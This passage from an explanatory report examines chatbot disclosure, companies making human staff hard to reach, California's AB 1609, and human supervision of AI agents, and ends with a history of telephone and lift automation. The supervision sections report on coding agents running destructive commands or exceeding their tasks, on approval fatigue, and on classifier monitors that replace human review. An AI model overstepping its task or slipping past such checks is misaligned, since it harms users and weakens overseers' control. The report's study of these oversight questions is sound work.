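The researchers could rule out an effect of the label alone larger than 3.7 points in either direction. People also did not find the labelled chatbot noticeably colder or more manipulative. The label probably made little difference because it told them nothing new, since 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one, so polls that ask customers whether a company's AI identified itself may be unreliable.

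This may also explain why disclosure mattered so much in the loan calls. Those customers may have thought they were talking to a person until the disclosure. If so, disclosure should matter most on the phone, when the voice could pass for human, and least in a chat window on a company's website, where many customers already expect a bot.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not measure how many people a label drives away, because participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages before they could continue, while real customers can leave at any time. Their experiment shows how a label affects people who stay. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human", and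 others saw warnings about its flattery. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

Revealing the instructions halved the chatbot's influence. It also led participants to judge the campaign's methods less acceptable and to support stronger penalties against it. A company that uses an AI agent to persuade people therefore has more to lose by revealing the agent's purpose than by revealing that it is an AI.

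A brief notice of that purpose may not be enough. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted certain products to online shoppers, and labels modelled on those already used by shopping sites did little to protect them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure worked better, perhaps because it showed people the chatbot's actual instructions, or because their study involved policy arguments rather than shopping.

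Suppose a bank has told its AI agent to talk customers out of disputing any charge under $100. Article 50 of the EU AI Act entitles a European cardholder to know that she is dealing with an AI, which she has probably guessed. Knowing about the instruction would be more useful to her, because she might then insist on the dispute or ask for a person, but the duty to identify the AI does not require anyone to disclose the instruction.

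## Do companies block the way to a person, and what do new laws require?

A bank can pay fewer refunds by making its employees hard to reach, even if its AI agent never talks customers out of their disputes. Some customers will give up on their claims, and the bank also saves the wages for the calls its employees don't take.

A company can save much more on unpaid claims than on wages when it makes employees harder to reach. Suppose the bank removes the option to press zero and 15 of every 100 callers give up as a result. If each call to an employee costs the bank $6, it saves $90. If the bank would have had to pay ten of those callers $84 each, it saves another $840.

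### How hassle can pay

*Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, a 2019 paper by marketing professors Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu, models this incentive mathematically. In the model, the first employee a customer speaks to can offer only limited compensation. To get more, she has to take the complaint to a manager, which takes time and is frustrating. Dukes and Zhu call this the hassle cost. She goes to the manager only if she expects the extra compensation to outweigh it.

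Suppose an online shop receives 100 complaints. First-level employees can offer a $10 credit, and managers can pay the full claim. Reaching a manager takes a second call and a long wait, which each customer would pay $25 to avoid.

| Customers | Claim | Extra money from a manager | What they do | Total paid with two levels | Total paid if the first employee could pay in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
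| 60 with a small loss | $30 | $20 | Take the credit | $600 | $1,800 |
| 20 with a large loss | $100 | $90 | Go to the manager | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 20 with a false claim | $30 | $20 | Take the credit | $200 | $600 |
| All 100 | | | | $2,800 | $4,400 |

The shop saves $1,600 without refusing anyone outright. Only $400 of that comes from people with false claims, and the other $1,200 comes from customers who really lost money. *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016) used an earlier version of the model to find the structure that would minimise payouts while still honouring legitimate complaints. That structure had several levels, with limits on what the lower ones could pay.

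*Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), Dukes and Zhu's own summary of the research, cites studies suggesting that women, African Americans and Latinos may face more hassle with customer service. If so, the extra hassle would lead them to take fewer complaints to a manager and receive smaller refunds on average.

The model is about human employees, but an AI agent that cannot issue refunds could do the first-level job and take all 100 complaints at very little cost. Customers could also use AI to undermine the strategy. If a customer's own AI agent waited on hold and argued with the shop for her, the remaining hassle might bother her only as much as losing $5, and she would pursue the extra $20. Personal agents such as Meta's Muse can already phone businesses.

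### When hassle stops paying

If each customer who leaves would have brought in $200 of future profit, losing eight of the 80 with honest complaints would cancel out the $1,600, and losing more would leave the shop worse off. Dukes and Zhu therefore expect the strategy to work best for companies with few competitors. They point out that United Airlines stayed highly profitable, with no noticeable loss of market share, after a 2017 video showed a passenger being dragged off one of its planes.

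Companies that depend on repeat customers have less to gain from putting them through hassle. According to the University of Minnesota, where Zhu works, such companies are likely to put fewer levels between a customer and a refund. RetailWire reports that they may also raise prices to protect their profits, so customers could end up paying for the better service. Marketing Science Institute's *Customer Frustration by Design?* adds that deliberately frustrating customers can damage a company's reputation and eventually reduce its profits.

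The writer Cory Doctorow makes the same point about competition in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots* (2026), arguing that bad service saves money only for companies with "hostages, not customers". Bank customers can leave, but not easily. The cardholder could move her account over an $84 charge, but she might not bother, because she would have to redirect her salary and every regular payment.

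### Evidence that companies do this

Complaints about chatbot loops and missing phone numbers are easy to find, but evidence that a company deliberately blocked access to a person is harder to find. Dukes and Zhu examined customer service at more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel, and found that most of the call centres had at least two levels. An Indian call centre for a seller of language-learning products forbade its first-level employees to give refunds. They could offer a replacement or check an order, but callers who insisted on a refund had to phone the seller's US headquarters during business hours.

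That case closely matches the model, but Zhu told the Star Tribune (*'Your call is important to us'*) that the research relied on anecdotes and published reports. Dukes and Zhu did not measure how common the practice is across industries. Companies can also have innocent reasons for using two levels, such as wanting experienced staff to handle difficult cases or check for fraud.

Long queues are even weaker evidence of intent. Calls arrive unpredictably, and a company that staffed for its busiest hour would have idle employees for the rest of the day. The Social Security Administration makes no profit from unpaid claims, yet its callers abandoned about a quarter of their calls in fiscal year 2025.

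Customers often fail to reach a person. In surveys by Kagan and colleagues, fewer than half of the people whose chatbot failed said it transferred them to someone else. Some of those companies may never have built a way to transfer customers, and a manager who looks only at the containment rate has little reason to add one.

### The commercial case for an easy exit

In its 2026 survey, Gartner found that 87% of customers considered it essential for companies using generative AI in customer service to provide a way to reach a human. Half said that generative AI made their interactions easier. Many of the 87% might rarely use the option, since it is easy to call something essential in a survey. But a company that makes it hard to reach a human is still withholding something most customers say they want.

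Gartner analyst Eric Keller advises companies not to make generative AI a compulsory first step for every issue. Customers who have to go through several failed attempts before reaching a person are less likely to use the tool again. He recommends that the AI collect information and attempt a solution only when its estimated chance of success is high.

An easy way to reach a person can even reduce the number of customers who need an employee. Suppose 100 customers can either phone the bank or open a chat, where an AI agent solves half of the problems it attempts. If the chat offers no way to reach a person, 40 customers try it. The AI agent solves 20 of their problems, and the other 80 customers phone. If the bank adds a "talk to a person" button, the number who try the chat rises to 60. Even if ten of them press the button immediately, the AI agent solves 25 of the remaining 50 problems,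 so only 75 customers need an employee.

That result depends on customers being able to avoid the chat. If all 100 had to start there, the button would not attract anyone new and could only add to the employees' work. A law requiring access to a person would therefore help customers most where the chatbot is compulsory, because those companies have the least commercial reason to offer it themselves.

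### California's right to a human

On 28 September 2026, California's governor signed AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1609*, 2026). The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue across the United States, whether or not they use a chatbot, and protects customers whose account address is in California. It does not cover government agencies, so it would not have helped Dolores Taylor, the Alaskan whose Social Security payments stopped, even if she had lived in California.

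During its business hours, a covered company must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it offers customer service. A menu option or a spoken request is enough. The company must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or give her an appointment within one business day. For example, if a cardholder asks for a person at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, her bank can comply by booking a call for 11 a.m. on Wednesday. Pharmacies can instead call back within one business hour.

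Once the customer has reached an employee, the company must try to keep each further wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. Under the law, business hours include either ten hours a day, five days a week, or eight hours a day, seven days a week. Outside those hours, the bank could presumably leave the cardholder with its AI agent.

The 15-minute limit does not apply to emails, web forms or voicemail. A company that serves customers online and has a customer-service phone line must display the number clearly on its website. A company without a phone line doesn't have to open one if customers can promptly reach a person another way.

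AB 1609 also bans large businesses from presenting a customer-service chatbot as human. If a reasonable person would probably mistake the chatbot for a human, the business must clearly disclose that the chatbot is not human. The disclosure must be in the same medium as the conversation, so a notice on the business's website would not be enough for a phone call. The EU's duty to disclose is broader, but it does not give customers a right to reach a person.

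Doctorow complains that the law exempts "the worst offenders", in which he includes phone and cable companies, utilities, hospitals and credit reporting agencies. The law does exempt credit reporting agencies and hospitals' communications about care and billing. But its exemption for utilities is narrower than he suggests. It covers telecommunications and water services only if they are subject to the state regulator's own service rules and comply with them. Electricity and gas companies have no general exemption, although emergencies such as grid failures excuse any company.

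### Enforcement

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers cannot sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, one $10,000 penalty is 0.002% of that revenue. But if a court counted each of 1,000 neglected callers as a separate violation, the maximum would be nearly $10 million. The law does not define how to count violations, so how well it deters companies will depend heavily on how courts interpret it.

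A company meets the good-faith requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. A bank that staffs its phone lines sensibly should therefore meet the requirement even on a day when some callers wait half an hour.

Prosecutors may struggle to find out how long people waited, because companies do not have to record or report their response times. Doctorow notes that customers who record their own calls could break the law, because California requires both parties to consent. A legislative analysis of the bill estimated that if the state's Department of Justice hired staff to enforce it, which it is not required to do, the cost would probably start in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

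The law also leaves the levels in Dukes and Zhu's model largely intact. It defines a customer service agent as a person who provides service or support, but does not require that person to be able to issue a refund. The bank could answer the cardholder in ten minutes with an employee who can only read out her balance. The one-hour limit on waiting gives her some protection if she has to queue again for a manager, but the bank can still send her away to fill in a form.

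### How five minutes became fifteen

The legislature relaxed the bill considerably between March and September.

| | March 2026 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | Good-faith effort to connect within 15 minutes or give an appointment within one business day |
| Longest single hold | 5 minutes | Good-faith effort to keep it to 15 minutes |
| Total hold time | 10 minutes | Good-faith effort to keep it to 1 hour |
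| Hours of human service | 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day | The company's own business hours |
| Phone line | Compulsory for companies that sell online | Not compulsory if customers can promptly reach a person another way |
| Large companies covered | Only those that offer a chatbot | All, apart from the exemptions |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 per violation, but only for a "pattern or practice" | Up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one, with no pattern needed |

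Most of these changes favoured business, but the last two made the law stricter. A company can no longer avoid it by removing its chatbot, and a prosecutor does not have to prove a pattern of violations. Legislators also dropped some tools for detecting violations. The January version, which only stated the legislature's intent, called for companies to track their own compliance, and the March version required them to set up a complaints process.

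The appointment option probably matters more than the extra ten minutes. It lets a company spread a sudden rush of calls over the following day, so it does not need to staff for the busiest moment. It also lets the company postpone calls, and some customers will miss theirs or lose interest.

### Arguments for and against

District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union whose members include customer-service workers, sponsored the bill. The union argued that automated systems trap people in repetitive loops and that being unable to reach a person can put someone's health or employment at risk. It also openly wanted to protect jobs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) records the union's warning that expanding the technology without protections "risks displacing workers".

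Opponents of AB 1609 included banks, insurers, technology companies and debt collectors. California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter on behalf of a coalition of these industries, argued that strict time limits would push employees to hurry and make mistakes, make it harder for companies to put urgent cases such as fraud first, and require extra staff that customers would ultimately pay for. The letter was about the June version of the bill. The final law answers part of the objection, because a company can give a routine caller an appointment and help a fraud victim immediately.

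The two sides also disagreed about privacy. In *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, Frank Arce, a vice president of the union, said that human support was better for privacy rights. The coalition had already argued the opposite in its objections to the March version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. It said that companies often record phone calls and so store sensitive information that a secure online process could handle more safely. Neither side offered data, and the better option probably varies by task. Uploading a document is easier online, but someone locked out of their account may be unable to use the online process.

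The most important disagreement was over who decides that the chatbot has failed. The coalition wanted the duty to apply only "if a customer service chatbot is unable to address the customer's concerns". Under that wording, a company could have made customers try the chatbot first and had a reason to claim that another attempt might work. The enacted law contains no such condition, so customers have a legal right to bypass the chatbot by asking for a person at the start of the conversation.

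InternetWorks, an association of online companies, argued that the bill would discourage useful AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the association feared that a company offering a chatbot to even a few users would take on costly obligations to all of them, including those who use the service for free. Companies might then go back to help pages and forums. This objection applies more to the March version of the bill than to the final one, which gives a large company the same duty whether or not it has a chatbot. The law also excludes services that have a free option.

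The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, criticized the five-minute version in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). It argued that the legislature should require companies to resolve problems effectively, whether a human or an AI does the work. That standard would match what customers want more closely than a time limit does, and would still make sense as AI improves. But it would be harder to enforce, because a company can count a customer who gave up as a solved case, whereas a prosecutor can check a 15-minute limit against a phone log. The foundation also pointed out that companies do not have to keep records of response times. This is true of the final law too, and requiring those records would help under either standard.

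### Other laws

According to the trade publication Contact Center Pipeline, an earlier California law, AB 578, regulated food delivery, the first category the state explicitly singled out. The publication expects similar rules to spread to travel cancellations, subscriptions and insurance claims.

Federal efforts had not succeeded by June 2026, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. President Biden condemned customer-service "doom loops" in 2024. In 2025 two US senators proposed requiring call-centre agents to disclose their location, or that they were AI, and to transfer customers to a US call centre on request. AB 1609 has no rule about where agents are located, and its definition of an agent includes contractors. A company could therefore comply by hiring workers abroad, which would satisfy many callers but not the union.

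### Slower AI agents, or more acceptable ones?

AB 1609 does not limit what an AI agent can do, and customers who are happy with one can keep using it. It mainly raises costs for companies whose automated agents work badly. In the first bank example, 35 of every 100 callers reached an employee and 45 hung up. If those 45 could all reach one, employees would take 80 calls. If an AI agent resolved 80 of the 100 calls, employees would take at most 20.

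The law could therefore encourage a company to buy a better AI agent, because customers who give up would no longer hide the failures of a bad one. Doctorow similarly argues that companies with good chatbots have nothing to fear, because customers will freely choose to use them. But people also decide based on past experience. If half of the bank's callers immediately asked for a person, employees would still take 60 calls with the better agent, which would attempt only 50 disputes and solve 40. A right to bypass AI agents protects mistaken refusals as well as sensible ones, and those refusals could delay the savings from automation for years.

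A guaranteed way to reach a person should also make some people more willing to start with an AI agent. Customers who were unwilling to use one most often told Gartner that this guarantee might change their minds. But it can only reassure customers who know about it, and the law only requires companies to make it simple to use. The June version also required it to be "clear and conspicuous".

Companies that sell AI agents seem to be designing their products around the law. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the transfer to a person into their products. Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This makes transfers cheaper for companies using its AI agents, but it also gives Zendesk a financial reason to want the AI agent to finish the conversation.

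The law will probably slow cuts to customer-service staff more than it slows the spread of AI agents. A company can install an agent as quickly as before, but it has to keep enough staff to answer customers who ask for a person. How many it needs will depend on how well the agent works and how strictly prosecutors enforce the law.

Companies will soon be able to measure the effect of this right. Because it depends on a customer's account address, a national bank that applied it only in California could check whether customers there were more likely to ask for a person, and more willing to try the AI agent first, than customers in other states. Many companies may find it simpler to give everyone the same way to reach a person, which would extend the benefit to more customers but leave no group for comparison.

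## Does user friction lead companies to reduce human supervision?

California's new law gives the cardholder a right to speak to a bank employee, but it doesn't require any employee to have reviewed the AI agent's decision to reject her $84 dispute. A company can therefore connect every customer who asks to a person without having anyone supervise its AI.

### Knowing, reaching and supervising

Customers may want to know whether an AI is acting, whether they can reach a human, and whether any human supervises the AI. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another.

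Customers of Lemonade, an online insurer, report claims to a bot named AI Jim, which pays some within seconds and passes others to human specialists. At the end of 2025, Lemonade automated roughly 55% of its claims from start to finish, according to its *2025 Form 10-K*, an annual report to US regulators. Customers knew they were dealing with a bot, but apparently no human reviewed the decisions on those claims.

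Alibaba did nearly the reverse in early 2024, when it gave some customer-service workers an AI assistant that drafted replies. The workers decided whether to send each draft, but customers could not see which words came from the AI.

User friction could reduce human supervision in two ways. When customers avoid AI, a company has a reason to move it to work they don't see, where it doesn't need their acceptance. People may also tire of approving an AI agent's actions, which gives its developer a reason to stop asking for approval.

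### Moving the AI behind an employee

*Generative AI in Action* reports the results of Alibaba's trial, which ran from 23 January to 19 February 2024 and involved 5,940 workers with less than a year in the job. Customers first dealt with a chatbot and reached a worker if they asked for a human. Alibaba gave 2,895 randomly chosen workers the assistant, which suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. These workers could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

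Workers with the assistant identified the problem 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter overall. Customers rated these workers 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale and came back with the same problem about as often as customers of workers without the assistant. These effects are small partly because workers used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats. The researchers estimate that using a suggestion in every chat would have raised ratings by 0.18 points.

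Ratings rose by an estimated 0.81 points for the fifth of workers with the lowest customer ratings before the trial, and fell by 0.28 points for the highest-rated fifth. The highest-rated workers spent longer away in other chats when they used the assistant, and more of their customers came back. Part of the difference in ratings changes may be luck, because workers who have an unusually good or bad month tend to return towards the average. The estimated gain for the lowest-rated group is almost the same as the raw rise in its ratings (0.80 points), so the analysis may not have removed much of this effect.

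When Alibaba let a supervised AI agent write to customers directly later that year, ratings for those chats fell by 0.41 points. The two trials covered different workers and problems, but a company that saw both results might well conclude that customers accept AI more readily when it works through an employee.

Having the AI suggest messages to employees, rather than send them to customers itself, increases human supervision at first, because an employee sees each message before the customer does. But employees may not check the messages very closely. Alibaba's workers sent the AI's suggestion unchanged in about four out of five chats where they used one, and they did this more often as the trial went on. The lowest-rated workers used suggestions in 40% of chats when the AI's diagnosis matched the problem they eventually recorded, and in 37% when it didn't. Among the highest-rated workers,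 the figures were 20% and 16%. Neither group filtered out many of the mismatches, although workers may have corrected some of them later in the chat.

There is no sign that customer resistance led Alibaba to put the AI behind its workers. It kept the chatbot as the first stage throughout, and its later trial moved in the opposite direction.

### Decisions the customer never sees

A company can also use AI to decide cases and have employees talk to customers. The cardholder might explain her dispute to a friendly employee, who enters it into the AI system and reads out its decision.

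US health insurers have attracted the most attention for this. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 84% of large insurers in 16 states used AI for some operational purpose, but this doesn't show how many let AI reject claims. KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* describes reports by ProPublica and others that insurers used algorithms to deny claims rapidly, apparently with little review by a doctor. At a congressional hearing, insurance executives denied the practice or avoided the subject, and Cigna's chief executive said AI is "never used for a denial". Both accounts could be true if the algorithms were simpler than what the executives meant by AI.

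Cost explains these cases better than customer resistance does. Mello and colleagues attribute insurers' rapid adoption of AI to the hope of streamlining labour-intensive reviews, reducing errors and freeing staff for complex cases. Patients don't normally talk to whoever reviews their claim, so automating that job does little to make them more accepting. Lemonade's customers deal with its bot directly, so the company is clearly not hiding the AI from people who dislike it. Lemonade reports that its cost of handling a pet insurance claim fell from $65 to $14 as that business grew.

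Public anger about automated denials has pushed some states to require more supervision. Four states passed bills in 2025 to stop health insurers from using AI to deny care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Arizona's bill requires a health care provider to review a claim independently before the insurer can deny it.

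### Approval fatigue

The evidence that friction reduces supervision is much stronger for AI coding agents, which write software. They run commands on a developer's computer, where a bad command can delete data or expose passwords, so many ask for approval before they act. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked before every command and every file change.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that repeated approval requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A developer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) said the requests defeated the purpose of working faster because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Wu, Wermke and colleagues also surveyed developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives usage data.

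| Group | Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users | Approve a request to take an action | 97% of requests |
| Claude Code users | Reject a plan the agent proposes | 39% of plans |
| Claude Code users | Start with approval requests switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |
| 203 developers | Often approve at least one type of action without close review | 64% |
| 107 software practitioners | Have become less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |
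| 107 software practitioners | Approve requests by default | 20.6% |

Most commands are routine, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Wu and colleagues found that even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents involving AI agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't.

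The approval requests themselves are partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports about AI agents and files, found that requests typically show the command but not what it will do to the user's files. A short, ordinary-looking command can start a long program that the user has never read. Some users let their agents act without asking because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session. This automatic approval played a part in 80 of the reports.

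### Automatic approval

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a mode in which a second AI system, a classifier, reviews each action in place of the user. The classifier allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent looks for another approach or asks the user. In August Anthropic made this mode the default for most individual and small-team users of Claude Code. In October it announced that most of its Claude apps would follow, which would extend automatic approval well beyond programmers.

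Approval fatigue was one of Anthropic's reasons for introducing auto mode. Some users had responded to the constant approval requests by switching them off completely, which left nothing checking the agent's actions. Another reason, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, was that frequent requests kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the mode completed about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review.

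Cursor, which also makes a coding agent, has done much the same. Its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats now have at least one interruption. Some of its large customers previously had interruptions in roughly 40% of chats. The 7% covers users worldwide, however, so the two figures do not show how much any one customer's experience changed.

Reducing human supervision doesn't always reduce protection. Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while a classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

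The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, and both missed 110. Requiring human approval as well as the classifier would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own files. But Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. People who choose automatic approval may do different work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

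These comparisons are with a form of human supervision that was already failing. Claude Code users reject plans 13 times as often as they reject individual actions, so they seem to pay attention when a request is worth reading. A developer could have the agent ask less often, and only about decisions that matter.

Letting users set rules in advance may not work as well. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an AI agent's work. Those who wrote their own rules blocked fewer actions that went beyond the agent's task than those who reviewed each action themselves or left the decisions to an automated reviewer. Most of their rules told the agent to ask for approval, and they approved much of what it asked for.

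### Supervising by interrupting

People who stop approving each action may still watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. In an Anthropic study from early 2026, new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets this as oversight changing form rather than disappearing.

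Surveys support the claim that developers keep watching their agents. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupted, redirected or stopped their agents when necessary, and in Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers watched the output and intervened. Some also adjust their supervision to the task. Kai, an engineer interviewed for Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, uses automatic approval for all his own coding but switches to manual review when the agent's work affects other teams.

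Interrupting an agent seems to keep it on task better than it keeps it safe. Developers told Wu and colleagues that they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A developer can usually see that an agent is building the wrong thing and correct it a minute later, but the agent may delete a database before she reads the command. Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not compensate with more safeguards, and were more likely to approve actions without close review.

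Human involvement also falls as the work gets harder. In Anthropic's study, people were involved in 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks but 67% on complex ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervisors who rarely have to step in lose track of what the system is doing and, over time, lose the skills needed to correct it. Most of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation, but the problem would affect people who interrupt an agent as much as those who approve its actions.

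### Companies that are keeping people

Gartner (2025) polled 163 customer-service leaders in March 2025, and 95% planned to keep human employees. Gartner also predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations expecting to cut their service workforce significantly would abandon those plans. This is evidence against a rapid move to service without people, but it is weak evidence about supervision. A bank that cuts its service staff from 1,000 to 300 has kept human employees, but those 300 may spend all day answering calls and never check the AI agent's decisions. The poll also recorded plans made when AI agents were much less capable.

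### Friction, wages or better models

Anthropic's own account shows that friction contributed to automatic approval. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted the mode because approval fatigue was pushing its engineers towards switching off the checks completely. But these users wanted AI to do more and disliked supervising it, so their impatience is no evidence that customers who avoid chatbots will cause companies to supervise chatbots less.

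Friction is also hard to separate from labour costs. If a developer paid $60 an hour spends 10 seconds on each of 100 requests a day, answering them costs her employer about $17 a day. The company might remove the requests for that reason even if she didn't mind them. Better models also give companies a reason to reduce supervision. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026), which reproduces Anthropic's study, reports that interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session over one period, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because they had less to correct.

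A developer could test how friction affects users by randomly varying how often the same agent asks for approval. If people who got more requests turned the requests off more often, neither wages nor a better model could explain the difference. It would be harder to show why a company changed its own policy. A researcher could compare the company's products that use the same model and have similar staff costs, but whose customers avoid the AI at different rates. If the company moved the AI out of sight or cut human checks mainly in the products where customers avoided the AI most, friction would be a likely cause. If it made similar cuts everywhere, or made them soon after each new model arrived, cost or capability would be a more likely cause. Either comparison would require data on how many of the AI's decisions a human actually reviews, which few companies publish.

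## Has customer resistance slowed automation, in the past and now?

A company whose customers avoid its AI may automate less, or later. If this has happened often, customer resistance should help explain why earlier machines that replaced service workers spread slowly. People disliked several of these machines at first, but the machines were also expensive, unreliable or hard to fit into an existing business.

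| Technology | First use | Wide use | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic telephone switching (US) | 1892 | 1950, when it served 75% of telephones | 58 years |
| Lifts without operators (US) | 1890s, in private houses | 1950s and 1960s, in busy office buildings | 60 years or more |
| Cash machines | 1967 | Early 1980s | 15 years |
| Self-checkout (US) | 1986 | 2020, when it handled 29% of grocery transactions | 34 years |

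The gaps are only roughly comparable, because "wide use" means something different in each row.

### Telephone operators

Early telephone callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and the operator connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch that eventually let callers dial numbers themselves. A US telephone company first installed an automatic switch in 1892, according to Purple Motes' *upgrading U.S. telephone network technology* (2010), but in 1920 only 2% of telephones in AT&T's network used one.

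AT&T ran most of the US telephone system and made its own equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied why the company took so long to replace its operators. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919. Dial service reached 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The company converted its last manual exchange, on a California island with about 2,000 residents, in 1978.

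Some AT&T customers were upset at having to dial their own calls. The company taught people how to do it through newspapers, radio, cinema and demonstrations, and had to make arrangements for those who refused. According to the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank, AT&T's managers had believed that operators gave customers a level of attention no machine could match, and that dialling pushed work onto the customer. These beliefs may have delayed AT&T's first attempts to automate.

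But AT&T also had practical reasons to wait. The automatic equipment it tested in the early 1900s neither saved much money nor improved the service. Mechanical switches took about another decade to match operators on speed and accuracy.

Even a good switch was hard to introduce, because operators did more than connect calls. They timed calls, wrote the tickets used for billing and helped people who had the wrong number. AT&T had to find other ways to do this work and supply new telephones, numbers and directories. Callers in large cities were used to asking for an exchange by name, so the company put letters on the dial to let them spell the start of the name.

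Feigenbaum and Gross capture this problem in a simple model. A company has several activities, such as billing and repairs, and each combines its own task with a shared one, call switching. Automating either task saves money, but having a machine do one and people do the other adds a cost. Suppose automating each task saves 3 cents per activity and the mismatch costs 4 cents. The company would lose 1 cent per activity if it automated only the switchboard. It would save 6 cents per activity by automating everything, but it would have to pay to change every department at once.

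The size of a town mattered too. A network with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 500,000 for a town with 1,000 subscribers and more than a billion for a city with 45,000. Operators found calls much harder to handle in big cities, so machines saved far more there. By 1940, AT&T or another telephone company had at least partly converted 98% of the 50 largest cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied, 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Customer resistance could explain this pattern only if people in small towns disliked dialling far more than people in cities did.

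Britain and Australia took about as long as the United States to automate their telephone exchanges. Both opened their first automatic exchange in 1912. Britain closed its last manual exchange in 1976, and Australia closed its last in 1991. State postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so the way the United States regulated AT&T probably doesn't fully explain the American delay.

AT&T's customers had very little power to resist dialling. The company usually converted a small city in a single day. In most places it had no serious competitor, so a caller who hated dialling could complain or have a secretary do it, but could not switch to another company. The telephone therefore shows that automation can take decades even when customers cannot stop it. It is weaker evidence about how fast a bank can automate, because a bank's customers can leave.

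### Were people afraid of lifts without operators?

People who discuss self-driving cars often tell a story about lifts (elevators). In the version broadcast by New Hampshire Public Radio (2015), the industry created a driverless lift in about 1900 and people hated it. The historian Lee Gray told the programme that passengers would look in, step back out and ask where the operator was. In 1945, New York's lift operators went on strike and brought the city to a halt. In the popular version, the strike persuaded building owners and passengers to do without operators.

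Andrew Miller, who writes about automated vehicles, used to tell the same story, but after checking it he concluded that it was "not quite true" (Miller, 2026, *The 25-Year Elevator Gap*). About 25 years passed between the first lift that could run itself and the first office tower that relied on such lifts, but he found that the strike did not end the delay.

The first elevators without operators served private houses and small apartment buildings, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. A second article in the series, by Gray and with the same title, lists eight steps that a passenger had to take, including opening and closing the doors by hand at both ends of the trip. The car answered one call at a time, so other passengers had to wait. It also had to move slowly to stop level with the floor. These limits were tolerable for a family, but not for an office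 building where hundreds of people arrived at nine o'clock.

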